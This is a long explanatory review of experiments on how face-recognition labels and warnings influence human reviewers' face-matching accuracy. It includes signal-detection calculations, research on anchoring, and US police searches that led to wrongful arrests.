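Each experiment tested 30 students at the University of Kent on the same 210 pairs of faces. Impostors are rare at borders, so 195 pairs showed the same person and 15 showed two different people. One photograph in each pair was taken under even lighting with a neutral expression, and the other came from a student identity card. A label in the corner of the screen read "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow.

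In the first two experiments, the label was right on 60% of pairs and wrong on 20%. The other 20% were labelled "unresolved", to imitate travellers whom a passport gate cannot process. Fysh and Bindemann rotated the labels across 15 versions of the test, so each pair had a right label for some students and a wrong one for others. Differences in difficulty between pairs therefore cannot explain the lower accuracy with wrong labels, as they could in experiments that used a real system's errors.

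Before they began, the students learned that every pair was already labelled with an identity judgement, and that most of these judgements were correct but some were not. In the first experiment, the experimenters told them to ignore the labels for that reason. In the second, 30 other students received the same warning but were told to check each pair carefully before answering.

| Instruction and type of pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label | Wrong labels per student |
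|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore, match pairs | 81% | 76% | 72% | 39 |
| Ignore, mismatch pairs | 69% | 63% | 61% | 3 |
| Check, match pairs | 85% | 74% | 66% | 39 |
| Check, mismatch pairs | 70% | 69% | 48% | 3 |

Students who tried to ignore the labels were less accurate when the labels were wrong than when they were right, by 9 points on match pairs and 8 points on mismatch pairs. If wrong and right labels had the same effect on accuracy, an average gap this large across both types of pair would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments.

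The figure for mismatch pairs is much less certain than the one for match pairs, because each student saw only three mismatch pairs with a wrong label, compared with 39 match pairs. Those three pairs produced only 90 answers across all students, so a difference of 8 points could easily be chance.

The "unresolved" pairs show roughly how the students did without an answer from the machine, although that label may have suggested that a pair was difficult. Accuracy on these pairs was between the other two figures and did not differ significantly from either. The experiment shows that the labels affected accuracy, but not how much of the gap came from wrong labels lowering it and how much from correct labels raising it.

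### Checking the labels

Among the students who checked the labels, the accuracy gap between right and wrong labels was about twice as large, at 19 points for match pairs and 22 for mismatch pairs. On match pairs, wrong labels significantly lowered accuracy and right labels significantly raised it, compared with "unresolved". On mismatch pairs, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 21 points, while right labels made almost no difference.

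Fysh and Bindemann infer that border staff are less likely to notice when a gate accepts an impostor than when it rejects a genuine traveller. That may be true, but the evidence here is weak. The 48% again comes from 90 answers, and the asymmetry did not appear among the students who ignored the labels or in an analysis of all three experiments together.

The averages in the table also give a rough estimate of the criterion. A wrong label on a mismatch pair is "same", so the students who tried to ignore the labels had a hit rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 39% when the label was "same". When the label was "different", the rates were 72% and 31%.

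c with "same" labels = −½ [0.88 + (−0.28)] = −0.30

c with "different" labels = −½ [0.58 + (−0.50)] = −0.04

The difference is 0.26, close to the 0.22 that Howard and colleagues measured with labels that were right half the time. For the students who checked the labels, it is 0.60. Sensitivity stays between about 0.9 and 1.2 in every condition, including "unresolved", so here too the labels mainly changed how much resemblance people required before answering "same".

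The students who checked the labels shifted their criterion by 0.60, less than a third of the ideal. Three in four of the labels that gave an answer were right, and for labels of that quality and a d′ of 1.1, the formula for the ideal difference in criterion gives about 2.0. These students had reason to use the labels, even though this meant accepting some wrong ones. Students who were trying to ignore the labels had no such reason, so the smaller effect on them is better evidence that people cannot fully ignore a label.

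### After a run of right labels

The students who checked the labels still rejected many right ones, on 15% of match pairs and 30% of mismatch pairs. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that a few obviously wrong labels early in the test had made them distrust the labels. So in a third experiment, they kept the warning and the instruction to check but removed all wrong labels from the first two of the three blocks. Another 30 students saw 112 right labels and 28 "unresolved" ones before the first wrong label appeared. In the first block, they also saw after each answer whether it was correct. In the last block, a fifth of the labels were wrong, as before.

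In that last block, students were less accurate with wrong labels than with right ones, by 25 percentage points on match pairs and 39 on mismatch pairs. Each student saw only one mismatch pair with a wrong label, so the second figure depends on 30 answers. A percentage based on 30 answers can easily be off by 15 points in either direction.

Besides encouraging trust in the labels, the feedback may have taught the students that "same" was nearly always correct, since 65 of the 70 pairs in each block were match pairs. Across all labels, their accuracy on mismatch pairs was significantly lower than in either of the other experiments. It fell as low as 40% on mismatch pairs labelled "unresolved", which gave them no answer to follow. A general tendency to answer "same" would explain these low scores but not the 39-point gap, because that gap is between two sets of mismatch pairs.

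Fysh and Bindemann also compared accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs between the experiments. Because they made three comparisons, they counted a difference as statistically significant only if its p-value was below 0.017. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance alone.

| Comparison on wrongly labelled pairs | p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the labels against checking them | 0.05 | No |
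| Checking the labels against checking them after a run of right ones | 0.10 | No |
| Ignoring the labels against checking them after a run of right ones | below 0.01 | Yes |

Only the groups at the two extremes differ reliably, and they differ in several ways at once. One group was told to ignore the labels, while the other had feedback, a long run of correct labels and instructions to check. The results suggest that telling people to ignore labels reduces the labels' influence and that a good record increases it, but they establish neither. These were also separate experiments, so students were not randomly assigned to their instructions.

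Even if telling people to ignore labels does work, they also lose the help of correct labels. On match pairs, when the label was wrong, the students who ignored the labels were 6 points more accurate than those who checked them, but they were 4 points less accurate when it was right. With a system that is right 99% of the time, these differences would lower overall accuracy on match pairs by about 4 points.

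### The missing comparison

All 90 students received the warning, so the study did not test whether it reduced the labels' influence. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues summarise the study as showing that wrong labels reduced performance "even when humans were warned". That is correct, but it is easy to misread as a finding that warnings have no effect.

A test of a warning's effect would show all reviewers the same labels but warn only a randomly chosen group. It would have to report accuracy separately for correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs, because a warning that made people distrust every label would help on the incorrectly labelled pairs and hurt on the others. No published face matching experiment appears to have done this.

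Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues gave some participants a neutral notice whenever the machine changed, and this notice is one of the nearest equivalents to a warning. These participants had also read beforehand that they would work with three AIs, called machines A, B and C.

The earlier comparison of accuracy showed a small benefit from the notice when the machine deteriorated and the pairs were of normal difficulty. The difference was clearer in how often people moved towards the machine's suggestion, which was on 22% of pairs without the notice and 11% with it. In the other three comparisons, which used harder pairs or a machine that improved, the notice changed this share by no more than 4 percentage points. Each group had only 20 people, and the researchers report no significance test for the notice. The notice also did not include a warning that a machine could be wrong, so any benefit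 may have come from reminding people that the machine had changed.

### Stating the machine's accuracy

A general warning leaves people to guess how often the machine fails. Carragher and Hancock criticise earlier experiments for this, because people cannot decide how much weight to give a label without knowing how reliable it is. Two of their own experiments tested whether giving people an exact figure for reliability helps.

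Experiments 2a and 2b used the same design as the other experiments, in which everyone judged 84 pairs of faces unaided and then 84 more with labels from a system. One system was right on 92.9% of pairs and another on 54.8%. In Experiment 2a, participants knew the system's exact accuracy. In Experiment 2b, the experimenters said only that the system would be right on "most" pairs, which was true of both systems.

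| System | What participants were told | People | Accuracy before and with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% accurate | Exact figure | 45 | 76.6% → 84.0% |
| 92.9% accurate | Right on "most" pairs | 52 | 74.3% → 81.2% |
| 54.8% accurate | Exact figure | 46 | 73.9% → 73.6% |
| 54.8% accurate | Right on "most" pairs | 49 | 76.0% → 75.0% |
| No labels, Experiment 2a | – | 45 | 76.3% → 75.1% |
| No labels, Experiment 2b | – | 47 | 77.8% → 76.6% |

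The good system raised people's accuracy by about 7 points whether or not they knew how accurate it was, and the poor system made no significant difference in either case. Knowing the exact figure had no statistically significant effect in any part of the analysis. The results did not support Carragher and Hancock's prediction that people without the figure would use the good system too little and the poor one too much.

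These results do not rule out a modest effect. The gains from the good system differed by less than half a point between the two experiments, but the margin of error on that difference is more than 3 points. Everyone in Experiment 2b also received some warning, so the comparison is between a precise warning and a vague one. The word "most" implies that some labels are wrong, and the standard instructions told participants to correct the system when they thought it had made a mistake.

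Carragher and Hancock also suggest that people can gauge a system's accuracy as they work with it, since the poor system's labels did not lower accuracy even among people who did not know how bad it was. Average accuracy cannot establish this, because people who relied on both systems equally could produce the same results.

Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 77% of pairs right, with a d′ of 1.5 and no bias towards either answer. Suppose also that each label, from either system, shifts the reviewer's criterion by 0.4 in favour of the label's answer. The reviewer will then be right on 87% of correctly labelled pairs and 64% of incorrectly labelled ones.

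| System | Calculation | Overall accuracy | Change from unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% accurate | 0.929 × 87% + 0.071 × 64% | 86% | +8.5 points |
| 54.8% accurate | 0.548 × 87% + 0.452 × 64% | 77% | −0.6 points |

Compared with people who saw no labels, Carragher and Hancock's participants gained 8.5 and 8.2 points from the good system and less than 1 point from the poor one. The invented reviewer's gains match those figures within their margins of error, even though this reviewer never notices that one system is worse. With the poor system, the gains from correct labels and the losses from incorrect ones nearly cancel, as they did with Howard and colleagues' labels. The real participants may have noticed the difference, but showing this would require separate accuracy figures for correct and incorrect labels.

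Ng also found that people were about as accurate with a system of limited reliability as they were without any system. In another experiment, such a system made people more likely to answer "same" whether or not the faces matched.

Experiments that give every participant the same accuracy figure cannot show how that figure affects them. Hua and colleagues gave all their participants a figure of 92.3%, while participants in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* were told that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. Comparing the two experiments would not isolate the effect of the figure, because they also used different systems, faces and tasks.

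### One system with three descriptions

Kokje and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the description of the system. In their first experiment, 94 people, recruited mostly from German universities, judged four blocks of 48 pairs of faces. One block had no predictions. In the other three, participants saw predictions from what they believed were different systems: one that was right 95% of the time, one that was right 70% of the time, and one of unknown accuracy. Each system's description stayed on the screen throughout its block. All the predictions actually came from Facenet, which was right on about 93% of pairs.

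The 70% figure is a strong warning because it implies that three in ten answers are wrong. Across participants, every block of pairs appeared with every description, so differences between descriptions cannot come from some pairs being harder. The published odds ratios give the following accuracy estimates for a typical participant and pair.

| Description of the system | Accuracy with right predictions | Accuracy with wrong predictions |
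|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate | 95% | 73% |
| 70% accurate | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown accuracy | 95% | 80% |

People who believed the system was 70% accurate seem to have caught more of its errors and rejected slightly more of its right answers, but the evidence is mixed. In the statistical model, the effect of the description differed significantly between right and wrong predictions. But Kokje and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared the descriptions directly and corrected for the number of comparisons. All the wrong predictions came from 14 pairs, and each person saw only three or four of them per description.

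If the estimates are right, the warning's effect on total errors depends on how accurate the system is. In 1,000 pairs, this system would be right on about 927 and wrong on 73. Describing it as 70% accurate instead of 95% would lead reviewers to make about nine more errors on the pairs it got right and five fewer on the pairs it got wrong. They would catch more of the machine's mistakes, but their average accuracy would fall slightly. An organisation that worries mainly about impostors might accept that loss.

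The participants also adjusted far less than the stated accuracies justified. Unaided, they were right on about 92% of pairs, so a person who believed the stated accuracies should have overruled the 70% system in most disagreements and deferred to the 95% system in most. By the formula for the ideal difference in criterion, the labels' effect should have been about 1.5 larger for the system described as 95% accurate, but the estimates in the table imply that it was about 0.3 larger. Some participants may have stopped believing the 70% figure, because the system was right much more often than that.

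Kokje and colleagues found the highest average accuracy when the system's accuracy was unknown. In that block, 40 people outperformed Facenet, compared with 30 or 31 in each of the others. The researchers suggest that not revealing the figure may be better, but stress that the differences in performance were not significant. The result gives reason to doubt that publishing a high accuracy figure helps reviewers, but does not yet justify withholding it.

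Stated accuracy has a clearer effect in a related task. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people decided whether faces were real or computer-generated, with help from systems that were right 60% or 90% of the time. People who were falsely told that the 90% system was right only 60% of the time agreed with it less often than people who knew its true accuracy. But they agreed with it more often than other people agreed with the real 60% system, and the paper interprets this as evidence that people can recognise good performance. Part of that difference would arise even if people ignored the systems, because people who are usually right will agree more often with a more accurate system. Even people who knew they had the 90% system were right only 65% of the time.

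### Warnings about individual pairs

A stated accuracy applies to every label equally, but to catch a particular error, a reviewer needs to know which labels are doubtful. A warning could be more useful if it appeared only beside doubtful labels.

The "unresolved" label was a simple warning of this kind, since the machine gave no answer and left the decision to the person. In *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task*, Salehi, Chiou and colleagues (2021) examined how the share of pairs a system leaves to people affects their accuracy and trust. Deferral removes a possibly wrong label, but the person still has to match the faces unaided. In Fysh and Bindemann's first two experiments, people doing this were right on about three-quarters of match pairs and two-thirds of mismatch pairs.

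A similarity score can also act as a warning, because a system's errors tend to have scores near its threshold. In Experiment 1b, Carragher and Hancock displayed a score beside each label, for example "0.75 (same)", and told participants that the threshold was 0.50. The two wrong labels in each set had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than the score of any correct label. The 48 participants' average accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.6% with the scores, a gain of about 10 points, compared with 8 in the otherwise identical experiment without scores. The difference between these gains was not significant, and with only two wrong labels per person, average accuracy is almost no guide to whether the scores helped people find the wrong labels.

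Kokje and colleagues examined wrong predictions in their third experiment. Each of the 75 participants saw 80 face pairs with a prediction and a similarity percentage, and another 80 with only a prediction. Each set included six wrong predictions. Most of these had scores near the threshold, so the warning was on the screen. Even so, the percentages improved accuracy only when the prediction was right. When it was wrong, people were slightly less accurate with the percentage than without it, but the difference was not significant. They also became more certain of their answers.

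People may have found it hard to use the percentages as warnings. Facenet's threshold corresponds to a similarity of 60%. Someone who does not know this cannot tell that a score of 62% was nearly a "mismatch", and may see the number as further support for the prediction. Ng likewise found that showing dissimilarity scores beside wrong labels did not change people's decisions or how well their trust matched the system's accuracy.

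A plain message such as "this answer may be wrong", shown only beside doubtful labels, would be easier to understand than a score. No face matching experiment appears to have compared reviewers who saw such a message with reviewers who did not.

The best evidence from professionals comes from a test of a broader set of information. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports an experiment with 146 security officers from three US airports. Each officer judged 80 pairs of faces, half easy and half difficult, with many of the difficult pairs drawn from a database of siblings. The algorithm was right on more than 95% of the easy pairs and about 60% of the difficult ones. All the officers knew it could be wrong, and all gave their own answer before they saw its decision.

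The researchers randomly assigned half the officers to a version that showed the algorithm's confidence in each decision and offered a page with details of its performance. The other half saw little more than the decision.

| | Detailed version | Basic version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 75% | 0.097 |
| Average time per decision | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 0.010 |
| Trust, first questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 |
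| Trust, second questionnaire | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 |
| Perceived risk | 2.67 | 3.10 | 0.021 |

The officers with the detailed version took longer and were slightly more accurate, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. They also saw the system as less risky and trusted it more on one of the two questionnaires, although the extra information included how often it failed. The accuracy figures combine pairs the algorithm got right with pairs it got wrong, so they do not show whether these officers caught more of its errors.

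## Why a general warning does not prevent the influence

A warning that some labels are wrong doesn't identify which ones. For each pair, the reviewer still has only the two faces and a label that is probably right. Even a reviewer who weighed the faces and the label perfectly would accept most of an accurate machine's errors.

### An ideal reviewer with an accurate machine

Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.67, the average unaided score of the people who later saw labels in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment. Half the pairs are match pairs. The machine is right on 92.9% of pairs and errs equally often on match and mismatch pairs. Its errors are unrelated to how the faces look to the reviewer. The reviewer knows all this and wants to get as many answers right as possible.

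Signal detection theory treats the reviewer's impression of a pair as a number, x, which is higher the more the faces look like one person. For match pairs, x averages half of d′, or 0.835, and for mismatch pairs it averages −0.835, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An impression of x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a match pair as from a mismatch pair.

Suppose the label is "same". The odds that it is right are 0.929 ÷ 0.071, or about 13 to 1, so the reviewer should overrule it only if the faces favour "different" by more than 13 to 1:

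e^(−1.67x) > 13.1, so x < −ln(13.1) ÷ 1.67 = −1.54

If the pair is really a mismatch, x averages −0.835. The cut-off is then 0.705 standard deviations below the average, and only 24% of these false matches fall below it. If the pair is a true match, the cut-off is 2.375 standard deviations below the average, so the reviewer wrongly overrules 0.9% of the right labels. The same shares apply in reverse when the label is "different". Accuracy is therefore

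0.929 × 99.1% + 0.071 × 24% = 93.8%

The next table repeats the calculation for a machine that is right on 97.6% of pairs.

| | No machine | 92.9% accurate | 97.6% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds from the faces needed to overrule the label | – | 13 to 1 | 41 to 1 |
| False matches caught | 80% | 24% | 8% |
| Right labels overruled | – | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy of the final answers | 80% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

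The "no machine" column gives the share of mismatch pairs the reviewer would judge correctly unaided. With a machine that was right 99.9% of the time, the reviewer would catch only about one false match in 2,000.

A general warning does not help this reviewer, who already knows exactly how often the machine fails. Knowing which labels were doubtful would help a great deal. If the reviewer knew that the labels on a group of pairs were right only half the time, they would judge those pairs by the faces alone and catch 80% of the false matches.

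A warning can still change behaviour by making the machine seem worse than it is. If the reviewer believed the machine was 70% accurate instead of 92.9%, they would overrule a label whenever their own evidence favoured the other answer by more than 2.3 to 1. In 1,000 pairs, they would correct 45 of the machine's 71 errors instead of 17, but they would also overrule about 83 right labels instead of 8. Accuracy would fall from 93.8% to 89.0%.

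### When people and machines find the same pairs hard

In Carragher and Hancock's data, people tended to do worse on pairs that were also difficult for the system. This suggests that the pairs the machine gets wrong are harder for people to judge than other pairs, but the calculation assumes they are no harder.

Suppose an unaided reviewer would judge only 65% of the machine's errors correctly, compared with 80% of pairs in general. With the same cut-off, the reviewer would catch 12% of the errors instead of 24%. A reviewer who knew about the overlap should ideally overrule the machine even less often, because a false match would seldom look very different from a true one. The reviewer would then catch about 7% of the errors, and accuracy would be 93.1%, hardly better than the machine's own 92.9%.

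The result changes in the other direction if the machine's errors are easy for people to see. With errors that 96% of people would spot unaided, someone using the original cut-off would catch 58%. That is still far below 96%, so people can use the labels sensibly and still lose some accuracy on obvious errors. Someone who knew that the machine failed only on easy pairs could do much better, but a general warning does not provide that information.

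This explanation is based on arithmetic, but experiments with faces support its main premise. When participants in Hua and colleagues' study disagreed with a label, they were only slightly more willing to accept it if it was right than if it was wrong, so they had little idea which labels were wrong.

### Correcting for a known influence

People may be unable to give a label exactly the intended weight. In Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment, students who tried to ignore the labels were still less accurate when the labels were wrong.

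According to a 1994 review by Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, people can correct an unwanted influence on their judgement only if they know it has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answers to do so.

Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested whether warnings could meet these conditions. They asked 408 students, none of whom claimed to know much about the subject, to estimate how many physicians the local phone book listed. A control group saw no number before answering. The others first copied down a large ID number and said whether it was more or less than the number of physicians. Most of them also read a warning.

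The warnings differed in detail and timing. One said only that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers. Others added that large numbers raise estimates, and the most specific ones named the ID number as the possible source of the error. Some students read the warning before they saw the ID number, and others read it after comparing that number with the number of physicians. One group read it after giving an estimate, which they could then revise.

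None of the warnings removed the effect. The control group's average estimate was 219 physicians. Three groups learned before making the comparison that large numbers raise estimates, but their averages still fell between 487 and 539. The warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

The warnings did have some effect. Students who were falsely told that large numbers lower estimates averaged 641, significantly more than the three groups with the correct warning. The students who could revise their answers had averaged 745 before the warning and significantly lowered their estimates after it, though not by enough. Wilson and colleagues conclude that people can know which direction an anchor moves them but still cannot tell how far it has moved them.

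The students also thought the number had affected them less than it affected others. Those who reported no effect gave an average estimate of 365, well above the control group's 219. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, offering dinner for two as a prize for the most accurate answer did not measurably reduce anchoring, but it did make students think they were less influenced than other people.

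A face matching reviewer who has heard that some labels are wrong knows which way a label pulls, but not whether resisting it will help. Moving away from every label would make most answers worse. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, found a similar effect of uncertainty on numerical estimates. When people had more reason to be accurate, they moved further from an anchor only if they were sure which way to go. For example, someone who starts from 500,000 and guesses that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs may not know whether a better answer would be higher or lower. Applying this finding to face matching is an inference, because estimating a number differs from choosing between "same" and "different".

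### How well the anchoring results have held up

Research on warnings has produced mixed results. Wilson and Brekke's review, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), found that awareness eliminated the unwanted influence in some experiments, but in others people did not correct for it enough.

One proposed explanation was that warnings work only for anchors that people think of themselves. For example, someone asked when George Washington became president might start from 1776, knowing that the answer must be later. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, reported that warnings and payments for accuracy affected answers based on such starting points, but not answers based on numbers that the experimenters supplied. Under this explanation, a warning would not reduce the influence of a machine's label, because the label is also supplied to the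 person.

Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the warning experiment with groups of 207, 195 and 197 people, compared with 48 in the original, and only half of this finding held up. The warning again had no significant effect when people were given a starting number. When people came up with their own, it slightly increased adjustment in one group, made no difference in another and reduced adjustment in the third. The warning described an estate agent who relies too much on the price of the last house she valued, and asked people not to "anchor too much" on the first information that came to mind.

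Larger analyses provide more evidence that attempts at correction can work. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect (0.825 standard deviations). It also found evidence of smaller effects where researchers had tried to reduce the bias or rewarded accuracy, but comparing separate studies cannot show that these measures caused the difference. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested them more directly with 1,968 people. Attempts to reduce the bias weakened anchoring, while payments for accuracy had little or no effect. Information about whether the right answer was above or below the anchor also had little or no effect, which counts somewhat against Simmons and colleagues' explanation.

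These results rule out the claim that nothing can weaken anchoring. They do not show that a warning alone works, because attempts to reduce bias can involve much more than a warning, such as asking people to think of reasons the anchor might be wrong.

Researchers also disagree about how anchoring works. In one account, people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. In another, the anchor brings to mind facts that agree with it. If the second account applied to faces, a "same" label would lead reviewers to notice similarities and overlook differences, and deciding afterwards to distrust the label would not make them notice what they had missed. The metastudy's results fit the adjustment account better, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that people adjust steadily away from an anchor, and proposed discarding the current version of that account. The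 existing face matching measurements cannot show which account is correct.

### A run of right answers

A warning comes once, usually at the start, while each correct label afterwards gives the reviewer another reason to trust the machine. If a reviewer starts with no idea of the machine's accuracy and then sees 50 labels confirmed as correct, a standard rule of probability puts the chance that the next label is correct at 51 in 52, or 98%. The warning that "some labels are wrong" is still true at 98% accuracy, so it gives the reviewer no reason to lower that estimate. An ideal reviewer with that much trust in the machine would catch only 6% of false matches.

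The only direct evidence from faces is Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment. In that experiment, wrong labels did more harm when they followed a run of correct ones than when students had been told to ignore the labels, but the groups differed in several ways.

A study of mammograms shows a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

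| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it. However, all the radiologists saw the correct suggestions first, so it is unclear from the study how much of the drop came from seeing them in that order. The figures also combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. And choosing a mammogram category involves several options, so a suggestion may be more likely to decide the answer than it would be in a choice between two.

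### Misjudging one's own ability

To weigh a label properly, reviewers need to know how good their own judgement is as well as the machine's. Carragher and Hancock cite several studies in which people had only moderate insight into their ability to identify faces. A warning about the machine does not improve that insight.

The ideal reviewer's calculation shows how much misjudging one's own accuracy could matter. Suppose the reviewer is right on 80% of pairs unaided but believes the figure is 64%, roughly the mistake Carragher and colleagues found in their participants. With a machine that is right on 92.9% of pairs, this reviewer would need such an extreme impression from the faces to overrule it that they would catch only about three in every 1,000 false matches. A reviewer who believed the figure was 90% would catch 43% but would also overrule 3.3% of the machine's correct labels, so the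 final answers would be no more accurate than the machine's.

People's behaviour does not fit this explanation well. Participants thought they were right on only 64% of pairs, so they should have accepted nearly every label from a 95% accurate system, but they overruled many correct ones. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people's unaided sensitivity also did not predict how much the labels improved it (a correlation of −0.11 among 53 people, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.17).

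Even if reviewers knew their average ability, they could not use it to identify the machine's errors. They would need to know when a particular judgement of their own is reliable, and their certainty about a pair of faces is only a rough guide to that.

### Instructions and training in other jobs

Research on pilots, doctors and operators of industrial systems has tested warnings more often than research on face matching has. An influential review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners. It links the bias to attention and to complacency, which is the poor monitoring that occurs when several tasks compete for attention. Fysh and Bindemann note that a border officer may have to watch up to seven passport gates at once. Participants in the face matching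 experiments judged one pair at a time, so the results may understate this problem.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success from teaching people about the bias, prompting them to verify the machine's answers or exposing them to its failures. It also reports that more accurate systems increase the bias, leaving people less able to notice the remaining errors. Some people followed the machine even after looking at information that proved it wrong.

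Instructions can sometimes reduce automation bias, even if they cannot prevent it. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation experiment in which people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. In another simulation, making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published since 2015 and found that automation bias also depends on factors such as professional expertise and knowledge of AI.

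Encouraging people to verify may help less in face matching than in a cockpit. A pilot can often check an automated alert against another instrument that gives a clear answer, but a reviewer checking a label usually has only the same two photographs. Looking at them again may add little to the first impression.

### Bias or sensible reliance

A serious objection to calling the labels' influence a bias is that if a machine is much more accurate than a person, it is rational for the person to follow it, even though this means accepting some of its errors along with its right answers. The participants tested by Carragher and colleagues knew their system was 95% accurate, and they caught more of its errors than an ideal reviewer would have. The table shows the same calculation for that experiment, using the participants' unaided accuracy of 82% overall and 78% on the pairs the system got wrong.

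| Average errors on 40 pairs | Accepting every label | Ideal reviewer | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 pairs with right labels | 0 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 2 pairs with wrong labels | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| All 40 pairs | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

By this standard, the labels influenced these people too little, and a warning that made them more suspicious would probably have worsened their results.

But the table also shows that they were not relying on the machine rationally. They made 2.6 errors by overruling correct labels, about 12 times as many as the ideal reviewer.

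In Howard and colleagues' study, uninformative labels also shifted volunteers' answers, whether the volunteers were told that the labels came from a computer or a person. But these volunteers could not have known that the labels were uninformative. The influence of the labels in Fysh and Bindemann's study is harder to explain as rational, because the students were trying to ignore them.

People seem to adjust too little for how reliable a machine's labels are. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.67 should ideally shift their criterion by 3.1 between "same" and "different" labels when the machine is right on 92.9% of pairs, but by only 0.2 when it is right on 54.8%. Carragher and Hancock's average results for these two machines are compatible with a shift of about 0.8 for both, which would suit a machine that was right about two-thirds of the time. Kokje and colleagues also found that people adjusted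 far less to a system's stated accuracy than they should have. Neither experiment measured precisely how much weight people gave each label, but both are consistent with reviewers leaning moderately towards any label, which means they follow a poor machine too much and a good one too little.

The rational policy also depends on how bad each kind of error is. So far, the ideal reviewer has treated a false match and a missed match as equally bad. If a false match were ten times as bad, the reviewer should overrule a "same" label from the 92.9% machine at odds of 1.3 to 1 instead of 13 to 1. They would then catch 75% of the false matches, but also reject 16% of the true matches that the machine had labelled correctly. Reviewers who are warned only that the machine can be wrong have to guess which of these two policies their employer wants.

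## Police searches, wrongful arrests and printed warnings

American police are often warned that a face recognition result is only a lead and does not identify anyone. The warning is printed on the search report or written into department rules. Police have still arrested at least 16 people after the software pointed to the wrong person. These arrests began with database searches, whose results are harder to check than the single pairs of faces used in most experiments.

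### A list of look-alikes

An impostor at a passport gate has to resemble the passport's owner, whereas an innocent person appears on the candidate list from a database search because the software picked the faces most like the culprit's. The sheriff of Pinellas County runs one such search system, FACES, for police across Florida. It held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida brought over a wrongful arrest. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that many images would return about 38 wrong faces on average.

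If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the reviewer usually cannot know whether the culprit is in it. In *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King*, prepared for a lawsuit over another of these arrests, King (2024) stresses that a search does not produce a positive identification and that nobody should expect it to.

Each extra candidate on a list gives a reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest of their three security ranges. If a reviewer judged each face separately and accepted wrong ones at that rate, the chance of accepting at least one would be 23% with three wrong candidates, 59% with ten and 99% with 50. These figures are only a rough guide, because real reviewers can compare candidates and may become stricter when several look plausible. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception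 and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) found lower accuracy with longer lists, and that police systems often return dozens or even hundreds of candidates.

People do poorly even with short lists. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues found that passport officers did no better than students, and both groups made errors on more than half of the lists. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better but were still wrong on roughly three lists in ten.

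Many people who run face recognition searches for law enforcement have not been trained to do so. A 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, cited in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making*, found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

Some invented figures illustrate how reliable a name from such a search might be. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the culprit is in the database in 500 of them. In those 500, the analyst picks the culprit 60% of the time and somebody else 15% of the time. In the other 500, the analyst picks an innocent person 40% of the time and otherwise rejects the list. Detectives would receive 300 right names and 275 wrong ones, so only about 52% of the names would be right. A name would be a useful lead, because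 the search has narrowed millions of people down to one, but a poor reason to arrest anybody.

### Scores and criminal records beside the faces

Many police systems display a score beside each candidate, along with personal details such as a criminal record. In the 2025 experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making*, psychologists at Towson University in Maryland tested whether this information influences reviewers. They recruited 156 American adults through Prolific and excluded seven who guessed the experiment's purpose, leaving 149.

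Each participant completed two simulated searches. In each one, they saw a surveillance image from a real criminal case and three candidates that face recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers had actually found the candidates with Google's reverse image search and, after a pilot test with 91 students, kept the three that looked most like each suspect. All the candidates were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

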